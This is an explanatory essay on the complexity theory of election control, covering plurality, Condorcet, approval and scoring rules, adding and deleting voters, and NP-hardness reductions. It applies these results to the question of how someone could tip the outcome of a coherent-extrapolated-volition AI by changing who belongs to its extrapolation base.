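# Adding and deleting voters: what the theory of election control says about gaming an AI's extrapolation base

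## Extrapolated volition, voting rules and computational difficulty

Election control means changing the result of a vote by changing who votes or who stands, without changing anyone's preferences. Researchers call whoever does this the chair. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began the formal study of election control in 1992, and it is now a standard topic in computational social choice, which applies the methods of computer science to group decisions and to attempts to rig them. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2006) take their examples from American politics in *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*. A party adds voters when it sends vans to bring its supporters to the polls, and deletes voters when it runs advertisements to discourage the other side's supporters from turning out. Poll taxes and literacy tests deleted whole groups of voters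 at once.

Some proposals would have a very capable AI work out what a set of people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer, and then do that. Such an AI would offer a similar opening. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2025) names two other major attacks on elections besides control: manipulation, in which voters misreport their preferences, and bribery, in which somebody pays to change votes. Both look weaker here, because the AI would read preferences from a model of each mind instead of collecting ballots, and the better information might undo the effects of propaganda. Changing who belongs to the set gets around both defences, because a new member can be sincere and well informed and still tip the result.

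### Extrapolated volition and the extrapolation base

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a simple example of acting on what people would want rather than what they ask for. One of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who knows this and gives Fred box A has not helped him much. Fred's decision is for box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition.

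Extrapolated volition generalizes this to what a person would want if they were better informed, more reflective and had more time to think. In the example of the boxes, Fred lacks only one fact. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, even though no fact about the outside world has changed. To work this out, the AI would build a model of Fred's mind detailed enough to estimate what he would think after learning new facts, after a year of reflection, or after fifty more years of growing up.

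Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate the volitions of all humanity and have the AI act where they agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, gives two examples. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would presumably want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave those alone. The article also warns that CEV is far too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI, and recommends it only to people who are already very confident that they can get an AI to pursue a complicated goal correctly.

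The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. In Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, it is all the humans alive at the time, then about six billion people. Arbital also uses living humans, and discusses the alternatives of adding other mammals, the dead or every sapient being, or including only the people who contributed to the project. Its base includes infants, members of uncontacted tribes, and any cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of later revival) who turn out to be retrievable. So even with a base of living humans, somebody has to decide who counts, and births and deaths change the membership every day.

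The AI therefore extrapolates the volition of each member of the base, combines the results, and acts on the outcome. If the combining step works like a voting rule, the procedure is an election, and the terms of election control theory carry over as follows.

| In an election | In an extrapolation base |
|---|---|
| Candidates | The options open to the AI |
| Registered voters | The current members of the base |
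| Pool of unregistered voters | Everyone who could be made to count |
| A vote | A member's extrapolated preferences over the options |
| Adding voters | Creating members, or qualifying beings who did not count before |
| Deleting voters | Killing members, disqualifying them, or defining them out |
| Winner | The option that the AI carries out |
| Chair | Whoever can change the membership |

Two entries are less exact than the rest. The first is the voting rule, which stands in for a combining step that Yudkowsky left partly open, though he did not have a simple majority vote in mind. The second is the pool of voters. In the standard model the chair has to take their preferences as they are, but somebody who creates new minds may be able to choose what those minds want, which is a stronger power.

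### Voting rules, and five voters on whom they disagree

How much one extra member matters depends on the voting rule. For example, three of five voters might rank three options A, then B, then C, while the other two rank them B, then C, then A.

Under plurality, each voter gives one point to their first choice, and the option with the most points wins. Here A wins by three to two. Under t-approval, each voter gives one point to each of their top t options, so plurality is 1-approval. Under 2-approval, B wins with a point from each of the five voters, against three points for A and two for C.

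Borda's rule uses the whole ranking. With m options, a voter gives m − 1 points to the first choice, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero for the last, so with three options the points are 2, 1 and 0. A gets 6 points from its three supporters and none from the other voters. B gets 3 points as the second choice of three voters and 4 as the first choice of two, and C gets 2 points, so B wins with 7 points, one more than A.

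Plurality, t-approval and Borda are all scoring rules, in which the points a voter gives an option depend only on its position in that voter's ranking. Under approval voting, each voter instead marks every option they find acceptable and the option with the most marks wins, so the rankings alone do not determine the result. If each of the five voters marks only a favourite, A wins by three to two. If A's three supporters also mark B, B wins by five to three, although nobody has changed their mind about which option is best. This is awkward for an AI, because a designer who chose approval voting would have to say where "acceptable" begins in an extrapolated mind.

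The remaining rules start from head-to-head contests. An option that beats every other option head-to-head is a Condorcet winner. Three of the five voters prefer A to B, and the same three prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner here, even though Borda's rule elects B. Under Condorcet voting, as theorists of control use the term, a Condorcet winner wins and otherwise nobody does. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues give an example with no winner, in which the Queen, the Duchess and Alice vote on whom to behead. The Hatter beats the March Hare, the March Hare beats the Dormouse, and the Dormouse beats the Hatter, each by two votes to one, so nobody is beheaded.

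Copeland's rule and the maximin rule always produce at least one winner, and both elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Under Copeland's rule, an option scores one point for each rival it beats head to head and a fixed fraction of a point, usually written α and lying between 0 and 1, for each rival it ties with. Under maximin, an option's score is the number of voters who prefer it in its worst head-to-head contest. A scores three, B scores two (against A), and C scores zero (against B, which all five voters prefer), so A wins. Borda scores come from the same head-to-head counts. *Elections with Few Voters* (2014) gives an option's Borda score as the number of voters who prefer it to each rival, added up over all its rivals.

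The chair now adds one voter. The table gives the winner before the addition and after each of two possible additions, with α set at one half.

| Rule | Five voters | Add one voter: A, then C, then B | Add one voter: B, then C, then A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | A | A and B tie |
| 2-approval | B | B | B |
| Borda | B | A | B |
| Condorcet | A | A | nobody |
| Copeland | A | A | B |
| Maximin | A | A | A and B tie |

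A chair who wants A to win under Borda's rule can add one voter who ranks A first and B last, which raises A to 8 points and leaves B on 7. A newcomer who ranked A first and B second would give B a point too, leaving the two tied at 8. A chair who wants B to win can add a voter to get an outright win under Copeland's rule or a tie under plurality or maximin, but under Condorcet voting can only stop A from winning. Under 2-approval, neither newcomer changes the result, because B's lead is too large. The chair can also make A win under Borda's rule by deleting one of B's two supporters from the original five, which lowers B's score to 5 and leaves A on 6.

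### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

With five voters, anyone can find the right addition by trying a few. But if the pool holds 100 people and the chair may add up to ten of them, there are about 19 trillion possible selections. If the chair may add any number, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰. Whether the chair can avoid checking them all is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they take.

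An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and theorists usually treat these as the problems that can be solved in practice. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. For an input of size 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is the 31-digit number from the last paragraph.

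The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the gap with arithmetic. Euclid's method of repeated division checks whether two numbers have a common factor, and the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the number of digits. Finding the factors of a single number by trying every smaller number takes about ten times as many steps for each digit added. Both methods always give the right answer eventually, but the second has no realistic chance of finishing for a 400-digit number.

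NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw: assembling it may take a painstaking search, but anybody can see at a glance whether the finished puzzle is right. Voter control is in NP because, given a list of the voters the chair means to add, one can quickly recount the votes and see who wins. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most theorists believe that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, and all claims of computational hardness in voting depend on that belief. Nobody has proved it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a $1 million prize for resolving the question, as Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* recounts.

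Since nobody can yet show outright that these problems are hard, theorists compare them with each other, and the tool for this is the reduction. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a quick procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. If such a procedure exists, a fast method for Y gives a fast method for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin discovered in the early 1970s that such problems exist. Since then, the usual way to show that a new problem is NP-hard has been to take an old one and reduce it to the new one. (The direction is easy to get backwards. Reducing the new problem to a hard one proves nothing about the new one, because easy problems also reduce to hard ones.)

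*Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) gives a short example. The old problem is Partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers with an even total add up to exactly half that total. The new problem is adding voters under Borda's rule when voters have weights, as shareholders do. A voter of weight 5 counts as five identical voters whom the chair must add together or not at all.

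Call the total of the list 2K. Set up an election with three options, P, Q and R, in which the chair wants P to be among the winners. There is one registered voter, with weight K, who ranks Q first, P second and R third. For every number on the list there is one unregistered voter with that weight, who ranks R first, P second and Q third, and the chair may add as many of them as he likes. If he adds voters with a combined weight of s, then

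- Q has 2K points, whatever the chair does;
- P has K + s points;
- R has 2s points.

P catches up with Q only if s is at least K, and stays level with R only if s is at most K. The chair therefore succeeds exactly when some of the numbers add up to K, which is the Partition problem. With the list 3, 5, 8 and 10, K is 13, and the chair can add the voters of weight 3 and 10 to produce a three-way tie at 26 points. A method that quickly solved every election of this form would also quickly solve every instance of Partition, and therefore every problem in NP. The example also shows that "add your supporters" can be a poor guide, since nobody in this election ranks P first.

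All the rules described so far allow a quick recount, but not every rule does. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed electing the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that deciding whether a given candidate has won under Dodgson's rule is NP-hard. A designer who picked such a rule to frustrate manipulators would also make it hard for the AI to determine the winner.

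NP-completeness concerns the worst case as instances grow. Theorists measure an algorithm's running time on inputs of size n by the slowest of those inputs. If P and NP differ, no algorithm for an NP-complete problem has a worst-case running time bounded by a polynomial in n, though the slow inputs may be rare. The term applies to a problem with infinitely many instances, so no single election is NP-complete, and any given election may be easy or may be solvable with enough computing power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* observes that the worst case is often the more reliable measure unless one can make fairly specific assumptions about which inputs are likely to come up, and nobody has data on what extrapolated preferences look like. But a chair needs to win only one election, and Bui and colleagues caution against treating NP-hardness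 as protection, since many NP-hard problems have fast algorithms whose answers are close to the best possible.

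## The problem of adding or deleting voters, with an easy and a hard case

With five voters and three options, a chair can easily see which new voter to add. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, drafted in 1987 and published in 1992) showed that as elections grow, the difficulty depends on the voting rule. Under plurality the chair only has to count, while under Condorcet voting the problem is NP-complete. Later researchers have kept the paper's definitions with small changes.

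### The two problems, and what the chair knows

An instance of control by adding voters has four parts:

- a set of candidates, including the chair's favourite, c;
- the registered voters, each of whom ranks all the candidates;
- a fixed pool of unregistered voters, who also have rankings and could still register in time;
- a limit K on how many of them the chair may add.

In control by adding voters, the question is whether the chair can make c win by adding at most K voters from the pool. In control by deleting voters, there is no pool, and the question is whether the chair can do so by removing at most K registered voters. In both problems c has to win outright, so a tie for first place counts as a failure. Bartholdi and colleagues leave out tie-breaking rules so that their results hold whichever one an election uses.

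The limit K reflects a guess that the chair would rather get his way by registering few people than many. The fixed pool distinguishes control from strategic voting, in which a voter may report any ranking.

The chair knows how everyone ranks the candidates, including the people in the pool, and all voters vote sincerely. Bartholdi and colleagues did not think these assumptions realistic. They call them conservative because they wanted to show that control can be hard, and a chair who struggles with perfect information will not do better with less. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005) argue in *Anyone but Him* that complete information is a special case of any model in which the chair's information can vary, so a proof of hardness for the special case carries over to the wider model. Sincerity matters little because, as Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2008) observe in *Hybrid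 Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control*, the chair only needs to know how each person will vote, provided that nobody changes their vote in response to what the chair does.

This argument works in only one direction, because control that is easy for a chair who knows everything may still be hard for a chair who has to guess. That limits the easy results for human electorates. It matters less for an extrapolation base, because the AI has to work out every member's preferences anyway, and a manipulator who could run or copy that computation would have most of the information the model assumes. He would still need to run it on the pool of people who could be added, since the AI has no reason to extrapolate them until they become members.

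### Immune, susceptible, vulnerable and resistant

A voting rule is immune to a kind of control if the chair cannot use that control in any election to turn c from a non-winner into the sole winner. Otherwise the rule is susceptible. One example is enough to show susceptibility. Borda's rule is susceptible to adding voters, because in the five-voter election one extra voter turned A from a loser into the sole winner.

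A susceptible rule is vulnerable if a polynomial-time algorithm can tell, for every election, whether the chair can succeed, and resistant if that question is NP-hard. In practice, the algorithms for vulnerable rules usually also find a smallest set of voters for the chair to add or delete. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call a rule "certifiably vulnerable" when an algorithm can do this.

Immunity to control of candidates is attractive and sometimes possible. Condorcet voting is immune to adding candidates, because if c fails to beat somebody who is already standing, no newcomer can change that. Immunity to control of voters is much less attractive, because any rule under which enough new supporters of c can outvote the existing voters is, by definition, susceptible to adding voters. In the hybrid elections paper, Hemaspaandra and colleagues point out that a rule under which nobody ever wins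 is immune to every kind of control, and they give this as a reason for studying resistance instead.

They also corrected the definition of resistance to require only that the control problem be NP-hard. Bartholdi and colleagues had required it to be NP-complete, so a rule whose control problem was too hard to be in NP would not have counted as resistant. This could plausibly happen. When the chair's limit is zero, the control problem is just to decide whether c has already won, so under a rule like Dodgson's, where finding the winner is NP-hard, control is at least as hard as finding the winner.

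### Plurality: counting first choices

Suppose 162 people vote under plurality. Candidate d has 47 first choices, e has 45, c has 40 and f has 30. The chair wants c to win.

If he can add voters, he should look only at people in the pool who rank c first. Each of them adds one vote to c and nothing to anybody else, and all other newcomers are useless to him. Seven would bring c level with d at 47, and an eighth would give c a sole win by 48 to 47. So the chair succeeds if K is at least 8 and the pool contains at least eight people who rank c first. In general, a candidate who is k votes behind the leader needs k + 1 new supporters. (The published proof gives k, which would produce a tie and miss the authors' own target of a sole win. The correction does not make the problem any harder.)

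If the chair has to delete voters instead, he must bring every rival below 40. That takes eight of d's supporters and six of e's, 14 in all, and leaves both rivals on 39. In general, for each rival who leads c by n ≥ 0 votes, the chair deletes n + 1 of that rival's supporters, then checks whether the total number of deletions exceeds K. The method works only if c has at least one supporter, since otherwise no rival can fall below c.

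Making c win here takes 14 deletions but only eight additions, because each added supporter of c improves c's margin against every rival, while each deletion improves it against only one. When only one rival is level with c or ahead, the two numbers are the same.

Either method takes time proportional to the number of voters. With an extrapolation base of eight billion people, the chair would need one pass through a list of first choices and a second pass through the pool, which would be far less work than obtaining the list.

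### Condorcet voting: the exact cover problem

Under Condorcet voting, c has to beat every rival head to head, so an added voter's whole ranking matters. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that this makes the chair's problem NP-complete by reducing to it from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, a known NP-complete problem.

Twelve people have to share four cabins with three beds each, and only certain trios are willing to share a cabin. Can we choose four of these trios so that everyone gets exactly one bed? The general problem has m elements, where m is a multiple of three, and a list of three-element sets. The question is whether some of the sets on the list together contain every element exactly once. Such a selection is called an exact cover, and it always consists of m/3 sets.

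The reduction turns any such puzzle into an election. For twelve elements it works like this:

1. There is one candidate for each element, b1 to b12, and there is also c, so c has twelve rivals.
2. There is one registered voter, who ranks b1 first, then b2, and so on down to b12, with c last. At the start c loses to every rival by one vote to nil.
3. For each set on the list there is one voter in the pool. This voter ranks the three members of the set first, then c, then the other nine rivals in any order.
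4. The chair may add at most four voters.

Take a list of eight sets, which gives a pool of eight voters.

| Pool voter | Rivals ranked above c |
|---|---|
| P1 | b1, b2, b3 |
| P2 | b4, b5, b6 |
| P3 | b7, b8, b9 |
| P4 | b9, b10, b12 |
| P5 | b1, b4, b7 |
| P6 | b2, b5, b10 |
| P7 | b3, b8, b12 |
| P8 | b6, b9, b11 |

Each added voter helps c against nine rivals and hurts c against three. Adding two voters who ranked c first would be enough to make c win, but the pool has no such voters.

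A chair who works down the list might add P1, P2 and P3, who favour nine different rivals between them, and then P4. But P3 and P4 both rank b9 above c, as does the registered voter, so b9 beats c by three votes to two. With the same four newcomers, c beats b11, whom none of them favours, by four to one, and the other ten rivals by three to two. The large margin over b11 doesn't help c, because a Condorcet winner has to beat every rival.

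Suppose the chair adds P5, P6, P7 and P8 instead. Their sets form an exact cover, so each rival has exactly one newcomer on their side. Every rival then has two votes against c, one from the registered voter and one from a newcomer, so c beats all twelve rivals three to two and is the Condorcet winner.

The chair needs an exact cover. If two of four newcomers ranked the same rival above c, that rival would have three of the five votes, so no rival can appear twice. Four newcomers have twelve places above c to fill, and there are twelve rivals, so each rival must appear exactly once. Adding fewer voters also fails. With three, any rival that one of them ranks above c ties with c at two votes each, and with one or two, such a rival beats c. The chair can therefore succeed exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

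The construction for m elements is the same, except that there are m/3 − 3 registered voters, all with the ranking that puts c last, and the chair can add at most m/3 voters. (Twelve is the smallest m that gives any registered voters.) If the chair adds an exact cover, each rival has m/3 − 3 registered voters and one newcomer, a total of m/3 − 2, and c has the remaining m/3 − 1 newcomers. Conversely, suppose c wins after at most m/3 additions.

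- No rival can have two newcomers on their side, since that rival would then have at least m/3 − 1 votes and c would have at most m/3 − 2.
- The chair must have added somebody, because c was losing, and each newcomer ranks three rivals above c. Any of those rivals has m/3 − 2 votes, so c needs m/3 − 1 votes from other newcomers. That makes m/3 newcomers in total.
- These newcomers have m places above c between them, and no rival fills two places, so each of the m rivals fills exactly one.

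Building the election from the puzzle takes only polynomial time, so the control problem is NP-hard. It is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete.

The example is easy because there are only 70 ways to choose four voters from eight, and we don't need to try them all. P8 is the only voter who favours b11, so any exact cover must include P8. That rules out P2, P3 and P4, which overlap with P8. But with 300 elements and a pool of 1,000 voters, there are far too many selections to try, and there may be no element that only one voter favours.

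The limit does much of the work in this example. If the chair may add exactly five voters, he always fails, because they have fifteen places above c for twelve rivals, and any rival who appears twice holds c to at least a tie at three votes each. If he may add six, he succeeds with 18 of the 28 possible selections, since a rival can now appear twice and still lose by four votes to three. Adding all eight also works. So a chair with a little more freedom would have had no trouble with this pool, whereas with a limit of four exactly one of the 70 selections of four succeeds. (It also matters here whether a limit of K means exactly K voters or at most K. Bartholdi and colleagues state the problem for K voters but allow K or fewer in the proof, and later papers state it for K or fewer.)

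### Condorcet voting: deleting voters

For deletion, Bartholdi and colleagues start from the same puzzle and build an election in which c ties with every rival. For each set on the list, there is one voter who prefers its three members to all the other candidates and is otherwise indifferent. Each rival also has as many opponents as there are sets containing it. These opponents rank that rival below everyone else and are otherwise indifferent.

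Of the eight sets above, three contain b9, so three voters prefer b9 to c and three opponents prefer c to b9. The other contests are tied in the same way. The chair may delete four voters, and c needs to gain at least one vote in each of the twelve tied contests. Deleting an opponent only takes a vote away from c. (In the published proof, c gains one vote here, but the argument holds either way.) Deleting a voter from the first group helps c in three contests. Four deletions can therefore break all twelve ties only if the chair removes four voters whose sets do not overlap, and those sets form an exact cover.

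This proof is flawed because the model requires every voter to have a strict ranking, and the construction uses voters who are indifferent between most of the candidates. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, proved the result again without indifferent voters, so Condorcet voting does resist deletion in the model as stated.

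### Why one rule is easy and the other hard

Bartholdi and colleagues find that plurality is vulnerable to three kinds of control over voters, while Condorcet voting is resistant to all three. In these, the chair adds voters, deletes voters, or splits the voters into two committees that each nominate a candidate for a final vote.

They warn that a reduction can prove a problem hard without showing where the difficulty comes from, and they add an informal explanation. Under plurality, each voter supports one candidate, and the effect of adding one voter is the same whether or not the chair adds another, so the chair can sort voters into good and bad and count them. Under Condorcet voting, a single voter can tip several head-to-head contests, and another can tip some of the same contests in a different pattern, so their effects partly cancel and partly reinforce each other.

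This seems right, though "independent" doesn't quite describe what plurality has and Condorcet voting lacks. Even under Condorcet voting, a newcomer adds one vote to one side of each contest regardless of who else joins. The difference is that the chair can't classify most of these newcomers as simply good or bad for c. P4 helps c against nine rivals but hurts c against b9, b10 and b12, and whether c can still beat those three depends on whom else the chair has added. Under plurality, a newcomer who favours c helps c against every rival, and a newcomer who favours somebody else never helps c.

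The results are reversed for control of candidates. Plurality resists both adding and deleting candidates, because a new candidate can take first choices from several others. Condorcet voting is immune to adding candidates but vulnerable to deleting them, because neither changes the head-to-head results among the other candidates. A designer who chose Condorcet voting to make the extrapolation base harder to tamper with would still have to stop people from removing options from the AI's list.

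### What the authors claimed for hardness

Bartholdi and colleagues hoped that some voting rules might resist control even by a chair with perfect information and a large computer. But they note that control is technically easy if elections have a maximum size, because the chair can try every selection in a fixed (though possibly enormous) amount of time. They think experiments are needed to find how large an election has to be before control becomes impractical, and that the answer depends on the chair's equipment. They suggest that a committee election may be large enough if the chair has only pencil and paper.

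They also did not know how often hard elections come up. They would have preferred to prove that a typical election is hard to control, but they thought this was beyond the complexity theory of their day, and nobody could say what a typical election looked like. The older approach of counting the elections in which control is logically possible had a similar weakness, since researchers usually chose the distribution of votes for ease of analysis. As late as 2008, when they wrote the hybrid elections paper, Hemaspaandra and colleagues knew of no results on how often control problems are easy, although such results already existed for voters who misreport their preferences.

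Bartholdi and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they write that a chair who faces an NP-complete problem apparently has no method significantly better than going through all the possibilities. NP-completeness doesn't rule out methods that skip most of the possibilities, as the reasoning about b11 did, so long as they are still slow on some large elections.

Both Condorcet proofs use one rival candidate for each element of the puzzle, so harder puzzles mean more candidates as well as more voters. The authors note that the growth in work often comes from the number of candidates. Their proofs do not show that control is hard when an AI is choosing among three or four options, however many members the extrapolation base has.

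### Destructive control

So far the chair has wanted c to win, which is called constructive control. In destructive control, which Hemaspaandra and colleagues introduced in *Anyone but Him*, the chair wants to stop c from being the sole winner and doesn't care who wins instead. If c ties for first place, a destructive chair has succeeded and a constructive chair has failed.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues argue that excluding a candidate is worth studying, even though a sensible chair would rather pick the winner, because a chair may be able to exclude a candidate when picking the winner is too hard. They found this to be true of voter control under Condorcet voting. The chair can stop c by making c fail to win any one of twelve contests, and within a single contest every voter either helps or hurts c. Making c win is harder because the chair has to get all twelve contests right at once.

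In the twelve-element election, suppose the first chair has found the exact cover and c now beats every rival by three votes to two. A second chair wants to stop c. He can delete P6, who prefers c to b1, which leaves c and b1 tied at two votes each. He could also add any of the four voters left in the pool, because each favours some rival and would bring that rival level with c at three votes. Either change leaves the election without a Condorcet winner. The second chair needs only one voter and very little computation to undo a result that required the first chair to solve an NP-complete problem.

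The general method for deleting voters is to find the rival who comes closest to beating c and remove enough of the people who prefer c to that rival to produce a tie. If c leads the closest rival by 55 votes to 45, ten deletions are enough. For adding voters, the chair checks whether the pool contains enough people who prefer each rival to c to close the gap, then picks the rival who needs the fewest additions.

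Plurality is just as easy. In the election with 162 voters, d leads with 47 votes and e has 45. A chair who wants to stop d can delete two of d's supporters or add two people who rank e first. If the pool does not contain two such people, he can try to bring another candidate level with d by adding seven people who rank c first or 17 who rank f first.

For any rule that always produces a winner, stopping a candidate cannot be much harder than electing one. The chair can check, for each rival in turn, whether he can get that rival elected, at least in a tie. With twelve rivals, he has to solve at most twelve constructive problems. This argument does not cover Condorcet voting, which can produce no winner, so Hemaspaandra and colleagues had to give the direct method above.

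They also studied approval voting and found the same results as for Condorcet voting. The same pool shows why making c win is hard. Suppose each of the eight pool voters approves of c and the three rivals in their set, and two registered voters approve of all twelve rivals but not c. The chair may again add four voters. If he adds P5 to P8, c has four approvals and every rival has three. If he adds P1 to P4, b9 also reaches four and ties with c. As before, only an exact cover makes c the sole winner. Approval voting adds up approvals and has no head-to-head contests, so the difficulty under Condorcet voting need not come from those contests. Control is hard here because an added voter can help c and three of c's rivals at the same time.

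A similar construction works for deleting approval voters. All the candidates start level, with eight approvals each in this example. Eight of the voters approve only of the three rivals in their set, and deleting four whose sets form an exact cover takes one approval from every rival and none from c. Stopping c from winning under approval voting, however, is easy. The chair picks a rival and adds voters who approve of the rival but not of c, or deletes voters who approve of c but not of the rival, until the two are level.

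| Rule | Making c win by adding or deleting voters | Stopping c by adding or deleting voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Condorcet | resistant | vulnerable |
| Approval | resistant | vulnerable |

A voting rule is susceptible to constructive control by adding voters exactly when it is susceptible to destructive control by deleting them, as Hemaspaandra and colleagues observe. If adding some voters turns c from a loser into the sole winner, then deleting the same voters from the larger election turns c back into a loser. The same equivalence holds between constructive deletion and destructive addition, but it does not extend to difficulty. A constructive chair has to find the right group of voters to add from a large pool, while a destructive chair starts with c already winning and can use any voters who stop c from winning one contest.

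How much this matters for an extrapolation base depends on what the AI does when no option wins. If it keeps the status quo, a manipulator who prefers the status quo doesn't need constructive control. He only needs to keep the leading option from winning, and working out how to do that is about as easy under Condorcet voting as under plurality.

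## Which voting rules make voter control hard

Condorcet voting and approval voting make it hard to get a chosen candidate elected by adding or deleting voters, but easy to keep a chosen candidate from winning. Several other rules do the same. A few rules resist both kinds of control, and some that are only slightly more complicated than plurality resist neither.

### Twelve rules compared

Five of the rules in the table below are new.

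- Under t-veto, each voter gives a point to every option except their bottom t.
- Under range voting, each voter gives every option a mark between zero and some maximum, and the highest total wins.
- Bucklin voting proceeds in stages. Stage one counts how many voters rank each option first, stage two how many rank it in their top two, and so on. The count stops when some option has the support of more than half the voters. If several options pass half at the same stage, the one with the most support wins.
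- Fallback voting works like Bucklin voting, except that voters rank only the options they approve of. If no option ever passes half, the one with the most approvals wins.
- Schulze's rule uses chains of head-to-head victories, and a chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. An option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

The results for plurality, Borda, Condorcet and Schulze come from a survey by Chen, Kaczmarek and colleagues, *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025). Most of the thresholds for t-approval and t-veto come from Lin's *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (2010). The approval row repeats the results of *Anyone but Him*. The Copeland and maximin results come mainly from *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* by Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), and from the earlier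 work on Copeland's rule that it builds on. Chen and colleagues credit the study of Bucklin and fallback voting to Erdélyi and colleagues, and that of range voting to Menton. Short arguments for those three rules follow.

| Rule | Electing c by adding | Electing c by deleting | Stopping c by adding | Stopping c by deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable |
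| t-approval | vulnerable up to t = 3, then resistant | vulnerable up to t = 2, then resistant | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| t-veto | vulnerable up to t = 2, then resistant | vulnerable up to t = 3, then resistant | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Borda | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Approval | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Range | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | vulnerable |
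| Bucklin | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Fallback | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Condorcet | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Copeland | resistant | resistant | resistant | resistant |
| Maximin | resistant | resistant | resistant | resistant |
| Schulze | resistant | resistant | resistant | resistant |

### Scoring rules: pairs are easy and triples are hard

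Under t-approval, a chair who wants c to win should add only voters who rank c in their top t. Each of these voters also gives one point to each of t − 1 rivals. Once the chair has decided how many voters to add, he knows c's final score and how many points each rival can gain without catching up. He can repeat the calculation for every number of voters up to K.

With t = 1, added voters who approve of c help no rivals, and with t = 2 each helps one, so the chair only has to count. With t = 3 each helps two rivals, and the chair has to choose the pairs carefully. Suppose c has 10 points and p, q, r and s have 11, 11, 10 and 9. The pool holds six voters, each of whom approves of c and a different pair of rivals, and the chair may add three. Adding three would bring c to 13, so to stay behind c, p and q can each gain at most one point, r two and s three. If the chair starts with the voter who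 approves of p and q, neither can gain another point, and only the voter who approves of r and s is still usable. The chair succeeds by instead adding the three voters who approve of s and one of p, q and r.

Choosing pairs under limits like these is a matching problem. Each rival is a point, each newcomer is a line joining two points, and the goal is to find the largest set of lines in which no point has more lines than its limit allows. This can be solved in polynomial time, and *Complexity of Conformant Election Manipulation* (2023) credits Lin with using such an algorithm to solve the problem for 3-approval.

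With t = 4, each added voter who helps c also helps three rivals, so choosing which voters to add is again an exact cover problem. Suppose each of the eight pool voters from the earlier example ranks c and the three rivals in their set in the top four places. If c starts with no points and each of the twelve rivals starts with two, adding four of these voters makes c the sole winner only if their sets form an exact cover.

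The other thresholds follow from the same count. Under t-approval, the chair deletes voters who do not approve of c, and each deletion takes a point from t rivals, so deletion becomes hard at t = 3. Under t-veto, the chair adds voters who veto t rivals, so adding also becomes hard at t = 3. To control by deletion under t-veto, the chair removes voters who veto c and t − 1 rivals, so deletion becomes hard at t = 4. In all four problems, control is easy when each useful voter affects at most two rivals and hard when each affects more.

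Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014), in *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, extended this to a complete classification for adding voters. A scoring rule is pure if the points for m options come from the points for m − 1 options by inserting one more number. This excludes a rule that switches from plurality to Borda when a tenth option appears. They proved that only four types of pure scoring rule are vulnerable to constructive control by adding voters:

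- t-approval for t up to 3;
- t-veto for t up to 2;
- rules under which only the top two places earn points;
- the rule that gives one point to a voter's first choice and takes one from their last choice.

The problem is NP-complete for every other pure scoring rule, including Borda's rule and the Dowdall rule. The Dowdall rule, which Nauru uses to elect its parliament, gives 1 point to a voter's first choice, ½ to the second, ⅓ to the third and so on.

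The fourth easy type is equivalent to giving 2 points to the first choice, 0 to the last and 1 to everything in between. Raising the first choice's score to 3 makes the problem NP-complete. A plausible reason is that under the easy rule each added voter in effect moves one point from their last choice to their first, so the chair can treat points as flow through a network. Under the hard rule, each added voter in effect gives two points to their first choice and takes one from their last, so the flow no longer balances.

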